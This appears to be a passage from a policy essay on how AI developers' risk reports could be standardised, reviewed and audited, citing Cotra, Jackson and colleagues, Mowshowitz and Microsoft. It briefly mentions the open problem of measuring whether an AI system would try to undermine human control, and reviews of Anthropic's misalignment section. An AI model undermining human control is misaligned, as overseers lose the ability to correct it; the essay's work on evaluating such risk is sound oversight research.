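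These differences are an argument for a mandatory template. If every developer had to cover the same period, use the same definition of catastrophe and give a numerical likelihood, a regulator could compare reports and notice when one company's estimate was far from the rest. Auditors would also have something definite to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' present safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. A template would also stop a company from changing its definitions between reports.

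Cotra, who works at METR, wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence before anyone sets standards, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Publishing this evidence would let companies copy what works elsewhere, bring in scientists with different incentives, and allow everyone to judge the evaluators. METR's own work consists largely of such investigations, but the argument does not depend on who carries them out.

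Jackson and colleagues give a technical reason to wait. Their workshop participants largely agreed that the field needs several kinds of risk model. A regulator deciding whether a danger has crossed a limit needs a model that is clear near that limit, while one choosing between safeguards needs a model that follows the causes closely. Using one model for both purposes can distort the answers. Having different models also provides a check. If two groups build different models and get similar results, confidence in those results should rise, and if the results differ, the groups can look for the assumption responsible. Requiring a single method would remove that check and give everyone the same blind spots.

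A requirement can also produce paperwork without improving safety, as Ontario's surgical checklists suggest. AI may already have an example. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the critic Nathan Calvin, who accuses Anthropic of writing a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with nothing binding on models it uses internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the separate document is necessary for flexibility. In either case, having two documents leaves readers unsure which one governs what the company does.

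The last worry is lock-in. *Trust but Verify* describes a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Risk scales are hard to change once companies have built their procedures around them. If a regulator had made the workbook's alpha version compulsory in 2024, developers would now be filing reports that contain its errors, including misprinted damage figures and misplaced poker hands.

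These objections are strong against prescribing a method and much weaker against prescribing a few facts that every report has to state. A regulator could require, for each risk:

- the harm in deaths and dollars, and the period covered
- a numerical range for the likelihood
- the assumption that would change the estimate most if it were false
- who checked the estimate, and what they could see

A developer could fill these in from the workbook, from a simulation or from an argument like Anthropic's. "Low" might become "between one in 10,000 and one in 100 over the next year". That range is wide, but a reviewer can disagree with it. A company might choose a range so wide that nothing could contradict it, though readers would at least see how little the company knows. In its 1988 request, the NRC similarly set the question and let operators choose the method. Having the list expire after two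 or three years would limit the damage if it turned out badly.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) focuses on evidence rather than forms. It calls for compatible test specifications, common standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, so that one country can accept another's assessment when the methods are equivalent. Fewer separate tests would benefit Microsoft, but also any regulator short of staff. Common tests would not make risk estimates comparable, because two developers can draw different conclusions from the same score, but they would narrow the disagreement to how each developer reasons from the score to the risk.

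### Who should build the risk model and who should check it

Some participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought developers should have to build at least the basic risk model, because they know the system best and can keep the model current. Outside evaluators should then be able to challenge or extend it with their own information. This division seems right. An outsider who builds the model from nothing will spend months reconstructing what the developer already knows, and one who sees only the finished report can check its logic but not its facts. The October review of Anthropic's misalignment section was based only on the finished report.

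The participants also held that no organisation should both help a developer with its risk model and later audit it. Jackson and colleagues suggest drawing evaluators from a pool, possibly at random, so that a developer cannot pick a friendly one. METR's example framework is public rather than a service to one client, but a regulator setting up such a pool would still have to decide how much help of this kind disqualifies an evaluator.

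Developers usually have a say in whether an outside check happens. The Code requires independent external evaluation, but *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, describes two exemptions. A developer is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption resembles the relief that nuclear operators earned with a good PRA, and might encourage careful documentation. The second weakens the rule most where evaluators are scarce, which is probably the case for the newest models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an external review of the company's Risk Report, but according to Mowshowitz, it had not done so for the August edition.

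Anthropic's report includes a review by Claude, which cannot count as independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model. Such a review takes little effort and can still catch gaps in the argument. Mowshowitz notes that this one raised a real concern about the alignment tests.

Nuclear operators solved part of this problem by reviewing one another. AI developers would find that harder because they compete directly, and Cotra observes that sharing detailed information privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Jackson and colleagues' participants suggested a trusted third party instead, like NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems. They also discussed a body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which would combine independent risk models into one assessment. However, participants noted that the panel's reliance on consensus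 has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer cautious estimates. AI companies and their governments would have similar reasons to press for low estimates of risk.

Microsoft wants mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, in addition to checks by the company and third parties. Unlike METR, governments can see classified information about attackers and compel disclosure, but they would still have to hire people who can interpret the results.

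An independent check is most informative when the reviewer makes an estimate before seeing the developer's. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of some disaster at 0.1% and the reviewer's own model gives 1%. Restricting one permission may still remove most of the risk in both models. Jackson and colleagues consider such agreement about safeguards more useful for many decisions than agreement about the total risk. The regulator could require the restriction at once and ask the two teams to explain the gap afterwards.

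The company with the email assistant could do the same on a small scale, though no law requires it, by exchanging assessments with a firm in another industry that uses a similar assistant. Each firm would receive the other's system description and test results under a confidentiality agreement, estimate the chance of a leak, and only then read the other's log.
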